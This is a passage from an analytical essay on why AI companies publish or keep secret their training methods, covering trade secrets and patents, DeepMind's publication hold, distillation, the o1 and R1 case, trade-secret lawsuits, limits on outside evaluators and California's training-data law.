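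Defensive publication is less attractive for a training method that a company uses only in its own data centre. Somebody else might patent the method, but would have trouble detecting infringement and might lose in court under *Alice*. By publishing, the company would give the method to every competitor to avoid a lawsuit that might never come. It could also apply for a patent itself. Richard Socher, chief executive of the AI company You.com, told Hemmadi that patents seemed "kind of silly" but could help prevent lawsuits and bring in licence fees. You.com had applied for one on using language models in search.

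### Why valuable methods became harder to give away

Socher recalled that everyone was publishing "in all the major labs, all the time" before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. ChatGPT showed how much money a company could make by selling access to a model.

The simple model of secrecy and patents helps to explain why this mattered. Let B be the value of everything a company gains by publishing a method, including recruits, reputation and sales of complements. The company does better by publishing than by keeping the method secret if:

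B > π/(r + λ)

Here π is the extra yearly profit from being the only company to use the method, r is the discount rate and λ is the loss rate. Unlike in the choice between secrecy and a patent, the size of π matters here. Suppose a method brings in an extra $2 million a year and would stay secret for one year on average. At a discount rate of 10%, the secret is worth about $1.8 million, and the company might gain more than that if publishing the method attracted two or three good researchers. If the market grows and the method brings in $200 million a year, the secret is worth about $180 million. Publishing may also help more with recruiting than before, but probably not a hundred times more.

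The model therefore predicts that companies will publish minor methods and hide the most profitable ones. Press reports from 2024 fit this prediction. ServiceNow was less likely to publish about technologies it was building into products, and when it did, it replaced its own data with public data. Daniel Zhang, a policy manager at Stanford, told Albergotti that large technology companies still published many papers, but these were less likely to reveal how the most advanced models worked. When Albergotti asked the head of a major AI company whether it would publish its discoveries, the executive reacted as if the question were crazy.

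### Counting papers

If companies hide mainly their best methods, counting papers will miss much of the change, but the counts still show how little some companies publish. John Ioannidis, who studies research methods at Stanford, and colleagues examined 317 AI unicorns (private companies valued at more than $1 billion) that existed between 1998 and 2025. Their July 2026 preprint, *Negligible participation in the scientific literature of AI unicorn startups*, counts only papers with a company researcher as first or corresponding author. They found 2,077, of which 1,389 were peer-reviewed and 688 were preprints.

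More than half of the companies had no qualifying paper. Together, the companies produced about one in every thousand AI papers published in 2025. The most-cited 5% of companies received over 90% of the citations, and OpenAI alone received nearly 40%. Only eight of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees had published five or more qualifying papers. Ioannidis, who in 2015 had pointed out the lack of peer-reviewed research from the blood-testing company Theranos, asked how outsiders could judge whether the companies' claims were true without published research.

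Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, replied that startups work much faster than peer review, which can take months or years. Many startups announce their research in blog posts and technical reports, which the study does not track. Ghosh thought it mattered more whether a company released enough code, data or weights for others to check and extend its work. These are fair reasons not to treat the figures as a measure of secrecy, although a blog post can also leave out the method.

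The study also omits papers led by a university researcher, and it pools papers from many years, so its total does not show whether companies have become more secretive. It leaves out large listed companies too, although *Who is leading in AI?* (2023) found that Google and Microsoft had produced the most publications and received the most citations over the previous 13 years. Many unicorns may have used other people's algorithms and had few of their own to publish. OpenAI's hundreds of mathematics manuscripts from October 2026 came too late to be included.

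Conference records show change over time more clearly. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to examine 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. The share of empirical papers with at least one industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then fell noticeably. But the conferences published ten times as many papers in 2024 as in 2014, so companies could have published more papers even as their share fell.

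Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, found a similar pattern in research funding. The share of papers at ten conferences that acknowledged industry funding fell from 11% in 2020 to 9% in 2022. This fall came before ChatGPT could have had much effect, so the boom in selling models cannot explain all of the decline. Gnewuch and Ruas suggest that large companies may have been moving to their own channels. The companies' work continued to attract citations, so they had less need for conferences to get it noticed.

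There is also some evidence that the number of papers has fallen. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that public AI research declined between 2023 and 2024, particularly steeply at Google DeepMind.

Since 2018, papers with industry authors have tended to document their code, data and experiments slightly more fully than purely academic papers, although over the whole decade the difference is small enough to be due to chance. Coakley and colleagues suggest that companies may now submit mainly research that no longer gives them a competitive advantage. If so, published papers would look more open even as companies became more secretive overall.

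Across all authors, the share of empirical papers that offered open code rose from 13% in 2014 to 69% in 2024. But *Position* (2026) reports that code sharing fell markedly in 2025 at all five conferences it covers, a partly different set from the one behind those figures. The fall includes academic papers, so commercial secrecy is only one possible cause.

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) presents an annual index that scores companies out of 100 on what they reveal about their main models, whether or not they write papers. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but part of this fall may be due to changes in the scoring criteria and the addition of four companies, all of which scored in the bottom half. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, and that of the French company Mistral from 55 to 18. Adding companies did not affect these two scores, but the new criteria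 could have lowered them. The index also covers subjects such as energy use and social impact, so a company could publish all its algorithms and still score badly.

### Google DeepMind's six-month hold

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a stricter internal review and a six-month hold on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI, so that competitors would not benefit from its research. Researchers also found it harder to publish work that could expose weaknesses in Google's products. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies so that its teams could keep contributing to the research community.

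A delay lets a company use a method exclusively for a while and collect some of the credit later. In the simple model, a company that holds a paper back for T years keeps this share of the value of permanent secrecy:

1 − e^(−(r + λ)T)

With a discount rate of 10%, a six-month hold preserves about 42% of the value of a secret that would last one year on average. For a secret that would last five years, it preserves only about 14%. A short hold therefore suits methods that rivals would soon discover anyway. A company with a longer-lasting secret would lose most of the secret's value by publishing after six months, so it might not publish at all.

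If researchers value publication, a stricter policy should make DeepMind less attractive to them. Figures from Zeki Data, a British company that tracks technical staff, seem to support this. Zeki used public information on 20,900 people at ten companies to estimate that in the second quarter of 2023 DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for every one who left, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. DeepMind's share of such hires across Europe, Africa and the Middle East fell from 49% in 2022–23 to 18.6% in 2025–26.

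Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, told Nolan that the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules, but that does not show that the rules caused it. Three current and two former employees gave other explanations for the recent departures, including large cash offers from rivals, low morale and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies went public. DeepMind had also turned towards improving and selling its Gemini models, which may have disappointed the same researchers who disliked the publication rules.

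The publication rules look less important given where people went. In the year to August 2026, 25% of those who left DeepMind joined Anthropic, more than joined any other company. Anthropic had said in 2024 that it held back its findings on making models more capable for competitive reasons, though it was committed to publishing all its safety research. It still hired 22 people for every one who left in 2025. Someone might have moved there to publish safety research, but probably not to publish training methods.

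The evidence that the policy drove researchers away would be stronger if, after the policy changed, those whose papers DeepMind delayed left more often than colleagues doing similar work whose papers it did not delay.

### Companies that still publish their methods

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has continued to describe its training methods in detail. In 2024 it published group relative policy optimisation, a way to train a language model by trial and error. The model writes several answers to the same question, and the training system scores each one. It then calculates how much better or worse each answer is than the rest of the group:

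A = (score − average score)/standard deviation of the scores

If two answers score 1 and two score 0, the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so A is 1 for the good answers and −1 for the bad ones. Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. Earlier methods often needed a second neural network to estimate how well the model should do. DeepSeek's method doesn't need one, which saves computation.

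DeepSeek used the method to train R1, a model that works through problems in steps before answering. Its January 2025 report on R1 also described two approaches that failed. DeepSeek could have kept these failures as trade secrets, as the dye works could with its list of forty useless salts.

DeepSeek also lets people download the weights of its models, as Alibaba and Mistral do with some of theirs. But Stanford HAI describes DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba as "quite opaque" despite their open releases. DeepSeek has published algorithms but said little about its training data, which a competitor would also need to reproduce its models. IBM, which scored 95 on Stanford HAI's transparency index, gave outside researchers enough detail to reproduce its training data.

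A company that is behind the leaders may find it easier to publish. It earns less from keeping its methods exclusive, and has more to gain if developers notice its models and build on them. If that is why it publishes, its openness may not last. In February 2024 Albergotti called Meta the lone outlier among the big companies because it was still making its research public. Meta later released its flagship Llama 4 model without a technical report.

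### Withholding for safety

Companies also hold back methods that others could use to cause harm. A company may have both commercial and safety reasons for withholding the same information. Cohere told Hemmadi that it withheld some improvements to its models' performance for business and safety reasons. Anthropic was clearer in 2024, when it gave competition as the reason for keeping its capability findings private.

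Anthropic's reason for a later decision to withhold evidence is harder to classify. METR, an organisation that independently evaluates AI models, used internal data from Anthropic to estimate how quickly the company's models were improving. In the version METR published in November 2026, Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could accelerate other developers. This could be a safety reason, since faster progress elsewhere might leave less time to make powerful models safe. But a company would also want to keep such evidence from competitors for commercial reasons, and the redactions alone cannot show which reason mattered more. METR did see the evidence, so an outsider could assess it without rivals learning the details.

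Safety is a much more convincing explanation for what Anthropic and OpenAI did in December 2026. They jointly announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. They did not name the algorithms, and they are withholding the methods. Keeping the methods secret gives them no obvious advantage in selling AI models. Publishing would probably have brought them a lot of scientific credit, but it would also have helped criminals attack systems that still use the weaker algorithms.

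The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers. If so, the case for secrecy should weaken as organisations adopt those standards. Both companies plan to adopt them in the first half of 2027. Secrecy may not protect the older systems for long, because if two companies found weaknesses separately, others may find them too.

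Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, pointed out in response to the Ioannidis study that AI research can speed up the development of harmful models whether companies publish it or keep it secret. Publication lets more people misuse a method, but it also lets more people find defences against it. The companies could tell the government about the cryptographic weaknesses and withhold them from the public until organisations had changed their systems. A patent would be useless, because the patent office would normally publish the attack and criminals would ignore the patent.

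## How unpublished algorithms spread between AI companies

Competitors can still learn a company's training methods after it stops publishing them. Employees take what they know to competitors, researchers elsewhere rediscover a method or study the answers the company's AI models give, and sometimes another company publishes the same idea. In the simple model of secrecy and patents, all of these raise the loss rate λ. Nobody has surveyed AI companies about leaks as Mansfield surveyed manufacturers, so the evidence comes from a few well-known cases and the guesses of people close to the companies.

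### Researchers who change employer

A company can keep a model's weights on a few guarded servers, but its algorithmic insights are harder to protect. RAND, a US research institute, points out that these insights are also in documents and people's heads, and can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

People with these insights often move between companies. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that Google lost two prominent researchers in July 2026. Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, went to OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper went to Anthropic.

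In many places, an employer can use a non-compete agreement to keep a departing researcher from working for a rival for some time. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters, has refused to enforce almost all such agreements against employees since 1872. Its courts also reject the inevitable disclosure doctrine, under which a judge can block someone from taking a job because they would inevitably use their old employer's trade secrets. A researcher can therefore leave one company and immediately join a rival. They may not bring files or reveal trade secrets, but they will still know which experiments are worth running, and a court would have trouble separating that knowledge from ordinary skill.

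There is little evidence on how fast methods spread this way. Buck and Anders, in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, guess that an employee's private information is worth about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future. The AI company staff Buck asked gave similar answers. But the guess is about information that helps make AI safe, not information that helps build a competing model. It also compares employees with an outsider who regularly talks to them and sometimes hears what seem to be important secrets. The gap is presumably larger for an outsider without such friends.

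### Knowing that something works

When a company releases a model with a new ability, competitors learn that it is possible, even if they don't learn how it was done. They can then put more people on the problem with less fear of wasting their time.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from a research group that tracks AI progress, gives the example of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. DeepMind showed its results in late 2020 but at first revealed only the outline of the design. This was evidently enough for a small academic team to build a similar but less accurate system, RoseTTAFold, within seven months. RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2, and probably needed about half as much computation to train. The team published in July 2021, on the same day that DeepMind published its full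 method.

Companies can also discover the same thing without such a hint. In 2022 DeepMind published the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how best to divide a computing budget between a larger model and more training data. According to Buck and Anders, people at Anthropic and OpenAI already knew them. DeepMind's publication made them available to everyone else, and its two rivals could not prevent it. A secret that several companies have discovered therefore lasts only until one of them publishes it.

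### Learning from a model's answers

A company can also question a rival's model and train its own on the answers, which AI researchers loosely call distillation. DeepSeek used this method with its own R1 model, training smaller models on about 800,000 of R1's answers. One with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition, close to R1's 79.8%, but one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9%.

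Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models, which means training their own models on Claude's answers. MiniMax allegedly collected at least 10 million exchanges, which Epoch AI estimates could amount to 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). DeepSeek's 800,000 answers came to about 4 billion tokens. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation can reduce the computation a company needs several-fold.

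Distillation can transfer an ability without revealing the method that produced it. A company that trains its model on algebra solutions from another company's model may get a model that is good at algebra without learning how the other company achieved this. By contrast, a chemist who analyses a dye may work out how to make it.

It is unclear whether the law treats distillation as legitimate reverse engineering. Many AI companies' terms of service forbid it, but *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, a commentary by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, calls it an open question whether breaking those terms makes the copying improper. The nearest precedent is *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), in which a bot collected more than 43 million insurance quotes from a public website in four days. A federal appeals court held that this could be improper even though anyone could look up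 a single quote.

### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI said it had trained o1 by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, and that o1 did better with more training and more time to reason. It did not publish the method and showed users only a summary of the reasoning.

DeepSeek released R1, with a paper, on 20 January 2025. In the paper's main experiment, DeepSeek took a language model it had already trained and gave it problems, such as mathematics questions, whose answers a computer could check. It rewarded the model for correct answers and for setting out its reasoning in the right format, without showing it any examples of good reasoning. The model's score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. For R1 itself, DeepSeek first trained the model on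 a few thousand worked examples, which made its reasoning easier to read.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | An early version of OpenAI's method, known as Q*, already exists |
| February 2024 | DeepSeek publishes group relative policy optimisation, the algorithm it later uses to train R1 |
| September 2024 | OpenAI releases o1 |
| November 2024 | DeepSeek releases a preview of its reasoning model |
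| January 2025 | DeepSeek publishes R1 and its method |

The method behind o1 was secret for longer than the 130 days between o1 and R1, because OpenAI had already kept it quiet for ten months before releasing o1. About 14 months therefore passed before anyone published a comparable method. But Epoch AI heard by word of mouth that Anthropic built its own version about two weeks after OpenAI announced o1. If so, OpenAI had the method to itself for ten or eleven months. Either figure would put λ at roughly 1, close to the value implied by Mansfield's figures for industrial secrets. This is only one case, however, and as with RSA, the known cases are a biased sample.

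OpenAI has not published o1's training method, so it is also hard for outsiders to tell how much DeepSeek copied. DeepSeek had published its training algorithm seven months before o1 appeared, so it did not get the algorithm from o1. But it knew that o1 worked, which was a good reason to spend more on the same approach. Moonshot described a similar method at almost the same time as DeepSeek, which suggests that several teams were able to develop the idea, though all of them had seen o1.

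OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models. DeepSeek later wrote that it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, although the web pages it trained on contained some. Since OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning, DeepSeek could not simply have collected it from users' screens. DeepSeek might still have benefited from the answers of other OpenAI models while developing its own training method. It could have reached similar performance a few months later through copying, rediscovery or both.

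### How far behind are open-weight models?

Outsiders can regularly, if indirectly, see how fast competitors catch up by looking at open-weight models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took the best open-weight models available on 3 December 2026 and looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score. Epoch AI made a similar comparison for every day from January to late May 2026 and averaged the results. Its *Open-weight models* also lists comparisons of particular skills.

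| Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model (Raschka) | 93 days |
| Amazon Ergo, the leading US open-weight model (Raschka) | 177 days |
| General ability, January to May 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly from photos, September 2026 (Epoch AI) | About 7 months |
| Cyber capabilities, October 2026 (Epoch AI) | 6–7 months |

The figures depend on how and when researchers measure. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, and the gap grew by a day each day after that. Epoch AI counts an open-weight model as having caught up once the difference in scores is too small to be statistically clear. If it required the open-weight model's estimated score to be higher, its four-month gap would become six months.

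The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found that open models trailed by 4 to 6 months on benchmarks with public questions, but by 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers of open-weight models may be tuning them more heavily to the public tests.

Even a perfect measure of model performance would be weak evidence of which companies know which methods. Suppose a company discovers a training method on January 1, uses it privately, and releases a model on November 1. A rival hears about the method two weeks after the release, trains for three months, and releases an equally good open-weight model in mid-February. The performance gap is three and a half months, but the rival learned the method ten and a half months after the company discovered it. A second rival might match the model by distillation without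 ever learning the method.

Part of the gap between companies' models can also come from differences in computing rather than knowledge. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A company that spends so much less could know every algorithm Anthropic uses and still be unable to train an equally good model.

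Buck and Anders argue that AI companies do not have many important algorithmic secrets, partly because open-weight models are not far behind even though their developers have less computing power and worse data. This argument is reasonable if those developers rely on their own methods. But Buck and Anders acknowledge that many of these models probably depend heavily on distillation, in which case their algorithms are further behind than their scores suggest.

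### Taking rivals and employees to court

Lawsuits have so far done little to stop methods from spreading through recruitment. Elon Musk's xAI sued OpenAI in 2025, accusing it of poaching employees and encouraging them to steal secrets, including source code. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026 and again on 15 June, this time without letting xAI amend its complaint. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026), she ruled that asking a new hire to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft.

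xAI gave notice of an appeal to the Ninth Circuit in July, as reported in MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). On the same day OpenAI asked the court to make xAI pay more than $1 million of its legal costs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*.

If the case had gone further, xAI would have had to show that OpenAI used what the employees took. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* predicts that this will be one of the hardest questions in such cases. The owner of a patented training method has the same problem, because it is hard to detect infringement inside a data centre.

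Apple is doing better with a case against OpenAI about hardware. It alleges that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to get confidential information out of job applicants, which is a more specific allegation than that OpenAI asked them about past work. In October 2026, the judge said he was "highly likely" to grant Apple an injunction (Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026)). The trial is due in July 2027 (AppleInsider's *Apple and OpenAI won't face off over trade secrets until July 2027* (2026)).

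Prosecutors have an easier task when someone copies files than when an employee remembers an idea about training and mentions it to a new colleague, because copying leaves a record. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded more than a thousand confidential files to a personal account in 2022 and 2023 while secretly working with two Chinese technology companies. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. The files mostly described the chips and software that run Google's AI data centres, not training algorithms.

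### Limits on what evaluators may publish

Outside evaluators are another risk for companies because some work inside a company to assess its models. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI made a similar promise days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the talks as saying that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would take secrets to rivals, and discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once.

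*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that until at least 5 October, both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators published, though Anthropic's position seemed to have shifted by 8 October. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before decided for themselves what to publish, but that it kept a right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said that it removed secret details without seeking to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could say when it had made large cuts.

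The companies have some reason to worry, since an evaluator who learns how a model works could spread that knowledge as easily as a departing employee. But evaluators may need the same information to judge how dangerous the model is. If they could disclose how much was cut from their reports and on what subjects, readers would at least know where evidence is missing.

### California's training data law

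A government can also order companies to disclose information without offering them a patent in return. California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. The summary must cover the data's sources and scale, how the developer collected and processed it, and whether it includes personal information or copyrighted work (Hattingh, 2026, *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*). The law applies to models released since 2022 and has no exception for trade secrets. OpenAI and Anthropic have published their summaries.

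xAI is challenging the law. It argues that the law is too vague and forces it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment. It also argues that publication would destroy its trade secrets, and that this amounts to taking its property without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment forbids. The US Supreme Court accepted in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property for this purpose.

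The property claim has two versions. The bolder one is that California is appropriating the secrets outright, and Hattingh knows of no case in which a company has won on that basis. Under the more conventional version, a court would weigh the economic harm to xAI, the public purpose of the law, and whether xAI could reasonably have expected to keep the information secret when it invested in it.

Hattingh doubts that a high-level summary would do much harm. If xAI has a clever rule for choosing training data, it can say that it filters its data without revealing the rule. Researchers could still use the summary to look for biases, or for signs that a model had seen test questions during training. But Hattingh concedes that California might achieve some of these benefits by requiring companies to tell only a regulator.

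California can also argue that disclosure is a condition of selling AI services in the state, and that companies are free to refuse it. This resembles the disclosure bargain, except that the company gets market access instead of an exclusive right. The argument is weaker for models released before the law existed, because their developers can no longer refuse.

By July 2026 the case was before the Ninth Circuit. The Knight Institute, which supports the law, filed a brief on 22 July (Knight Institute, *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026). A victory for California would strengthen the argument for other disclosure laws, but AB 2013 requires only general information about data. Two state laws on catastrophic risks from AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, exempt trade secrets. None of these three laws requires a company to publish its training algorithms.

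## What algorithmic research costs, and how low costs change the incentive to publish

Since none of those laws covers training algorithms, the public learns one only if a company chooses to publish it or it leaks. According to the third premise, cheap research changes that choice and makes secrecy less harmful. But "cheap research" can mean that an idea is cheap to come up with, to test at full scale, or to copy once somebody has shown that it works, and one of these costs can fall without the others.

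### Ideas, tests and copies

The dye works' chemist might think of adding a metal salt one afternoon and try it in a flask the next day. Testing the process at full scale is harder. A vat the same shape as the flask but ten times as wide holds 1,000 times as much liquid and has only 100 times the surface to lose heat through, so a reaction that stays cool in the flask can overheat in the vat. Copying can be expensive too. American firms took nearly a decade to replicate the Haber-Bosch process, even though they could read BASF's patents.

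Someone with an idea for a better optimiser can likewise test it cheaply on a small model, and a full-scale test again costs far more. But copying an algorithm is usually much easier than copying a dye. DeepSeek's formula for comparing a model's answers fits on one line, and a competitor could probably add it to its own training code within days. It would run the code on chips it already has, whereas a dye maker might need a new plant.

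| Cost | Chemical process | Training algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Having the idea | A chemist's time | A researcher's time, or a prompt to an AI model |
| First test | A flask | A small model |
| Test at full scale | A pilot plant, then a full-sized one | Weeks of work for thousands of chips |
| Copying it once known | New equipment and a lot of practice | Often a few lines of code, plus the computing to use it |

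So far AI has mainly reduced the cost of ideas and of the code to test them. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that researchers without computing cannot find out which of their ideas work. Tadepalli uses a model in which the speed of progress is proportional to:

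(research labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45

If AI did the work of seven extra researchers for every human one, research labour would rise eightfold. Progress would then be about three times as fast with the same computing power, and eight times as fast if computing power also rose eightfold. A company that can use AI to produce ideas at low cost therefore has a strong reason to buy more computing power.

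This affects how much of the recent acceleration comes from AI. METR attributed about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration to AI, and Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read METR's report as showing that progress was already at least twice as fast as it was before AI contributed much. Tadepalli put AI's share below 50%, because Anthropic had also expanded its research computing. Both estimates imply that ideas have become cheaper, but Tadepalli's implies that more of the progress depends on computing that only rich companies can buy.

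### What companies spend on experiments

AI companies use most of their research computing for work other than training the models they release. Denain and Wu (2026) compared three companies in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. The last column is the product of their figures.

| Company and period | Spending on research computing | Share spent on final training runs | Implied cost of those runs |
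|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

The rest went to experiments, generating training data, and models the companies never released. The figure for OpenAI is the least certain. It comes from documents that journalists saw before the year was over. Those documents listed $1 billion for research computing over "multiple years", which Epoch AI took to mean two.

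If most of the cost goes to finding out what works, a rival that already knows could avoid most of it. Denain and Wu reasoned that companies behind the leaders should therefore spend a larger share on final training runs. MiniMax does, but its share falls to about 12% when its video models are excluded, and Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive.

Total spending is also rising quickly. Epoch AI put OpenAI's projected spending on research computing in 2025 at about $9 billion. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. These Anthropic figures include the cost of serving customers. Each experiment may still be getting cheaper, but companies are running more of them, or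 larger ones.

Companies with little computing power can still have good ideas. Epoch AI suggests that scarcity leads them to try risky methods that save a lot of computing, while the leading companies stay with proven methods because a failed training run costs them more. DeepSeek's methods are an example of the riskier kind. But a company still has to find out whether its method works on a much larger model.

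### Gains that appear only at large scale

Economists and computer scientists measure algorithmic progress by how much computing it saves. If a new algorithm needs only a tenth as much computing as an old one to reach the same performance, the gain at that scale is tenfold. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated a total gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

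In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the sources of that progress. They removed well-known improvements from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more computing it then needed. Most of the improvements had each cut the computing needed by less than half. The combined gain in efficiency over an LSTM, the older kind of network that transformers replaced, was about eightfold. Even after adding other researchers' estimates for improvements they could not test, they found a total gain of less than 100-fold.

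They then trained both designs at several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computing, from a factor of about 8 at a modest level of performance to 29 at a better one. They extrapolated this to 2023 computing budgets and estimated a factor of 352. The Chinchilla rule for dividing a budget between model size and data contributed a further factor of 3.7, and everything else a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, these give a total gain of about 3,400. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer and the Chinchilla rule account for 88% of that gain.

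If this is right, a company that can afford only small tests will have trouble telling a great idea from a fairly good one. Gundlach and colleagues add that some algorithms might do worse than existing ones on small models but better on large ones, so a researcher who ran only small tests would discard them. The dye works has a similar problem when it tests in a flask.

The figure of 352 relies on a long extrapolation, though, since the largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters. A small error in the measured trend would change the figure considerably. The study also stops at 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had searched data on published models for gains that grow with scale and judged them negligible.

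*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding and gives an extreme version of it as a formula, where A is the quality of a company's algorithms, T is its training computing and C is now the capability of the resulting model:

C = min(A, T) × T

A company with T = 100 reaches 10,000 whether A is 100 or 1,000. A rival with T = 1,000 would reach 1,000,000 with the better algorithms (A = 1,000). In this version, publishing the better algorithms would not help the smaller company. But the paper also suggests that researchers may have found methods suited to large budgets because their budgets were growing. If they had been trying to improve small models, they might have found more methods that help small companies.

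In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) thinks the effect matters little to one company measuring its own progress every few months, because its computing does not grow much in that time. The difference in computing between companies can be far larger. In Davidson's invented example, a method improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a small training run and by a factor of 4 in one that uses 100,000 times as much computing.

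### What an algorithmic lead is worth

Estimates of how fast algorithms improve have risen. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' figures imply that the computing needed for a given performance fell by a factor of almost three each year up to 2023. In December 2025, Ho and colleagues put the yearly factor at about six in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Sam McCandlish, another of the company's founders, made a similar statement, according to 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026).

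Kaplan adds that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that the largest models may have used more, since Kaplan says only "most". At the chip speeds and rental prices that Denain and Wu assume, 10²⁶ operations cost between $100 million and $600 million. If a training run costs $200 million and efficiency improves sixfold a year, a rival with year-old algorithms would need about $1.2 billion to match it.

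That makes a year's lead very valuable. Even a single method that saved 5% of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024 would be worth $250 million a year. As companies spend more on computing, the same percentage saves them more money, which gives them another reason to keep their methods secret.

Kaplan's article includes a graph of how well Anthropic's models have predicted text over time, published in response to a similar graph from OpenAI. Kaplan notes that companies rarely share such data. The graph could help companies agree on limits to the pace of development, and it shows competitors how fast Anthropic has improved without revealing its methods.

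### When cheaper research makes publishing pay

Suppose n rivals are working on the same problem, and each would rediscover a company's secret method at a yearly rate of h. If they work independently, their combined rate of rediscovery is nh. The secret can also leak, so the loss rate λ is at least nh. With five rivals and h = 0.1, the first rediscovery takes two years on average. If cheaper research raises h to 0.3, the average falls to eight months.

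The company does better by publishing if the benefit B, which includes recruits and reputation, is greater than the value of the secret, π/(r + λ). Rearranging this gives:

λ > π/B − r

The table uses a discount rate of 10% (r = 0.1) and measures B in years of the extra profit that the secret would earn.

| Benefit of publishing (B) | Publishing pays if λ is above | Average life of a secret at that λ |
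|---|---|---|
| 2 years' profit | 0.4 | 2.5 years |
| 1 year's profit | 0.9 | 13 months |
| 0.4 years' profit | 2.4 | 5 months |
| 0.1 years' profit | 9.9 | 5 weeks |

Cheaper research raises λ, which favours publishing, but it can reduce B. A remarkable result attracts less notice if five others appear in the same week. Publishing also gives competitors something to build on, which hurts the publisher more if they can improve on it in days.

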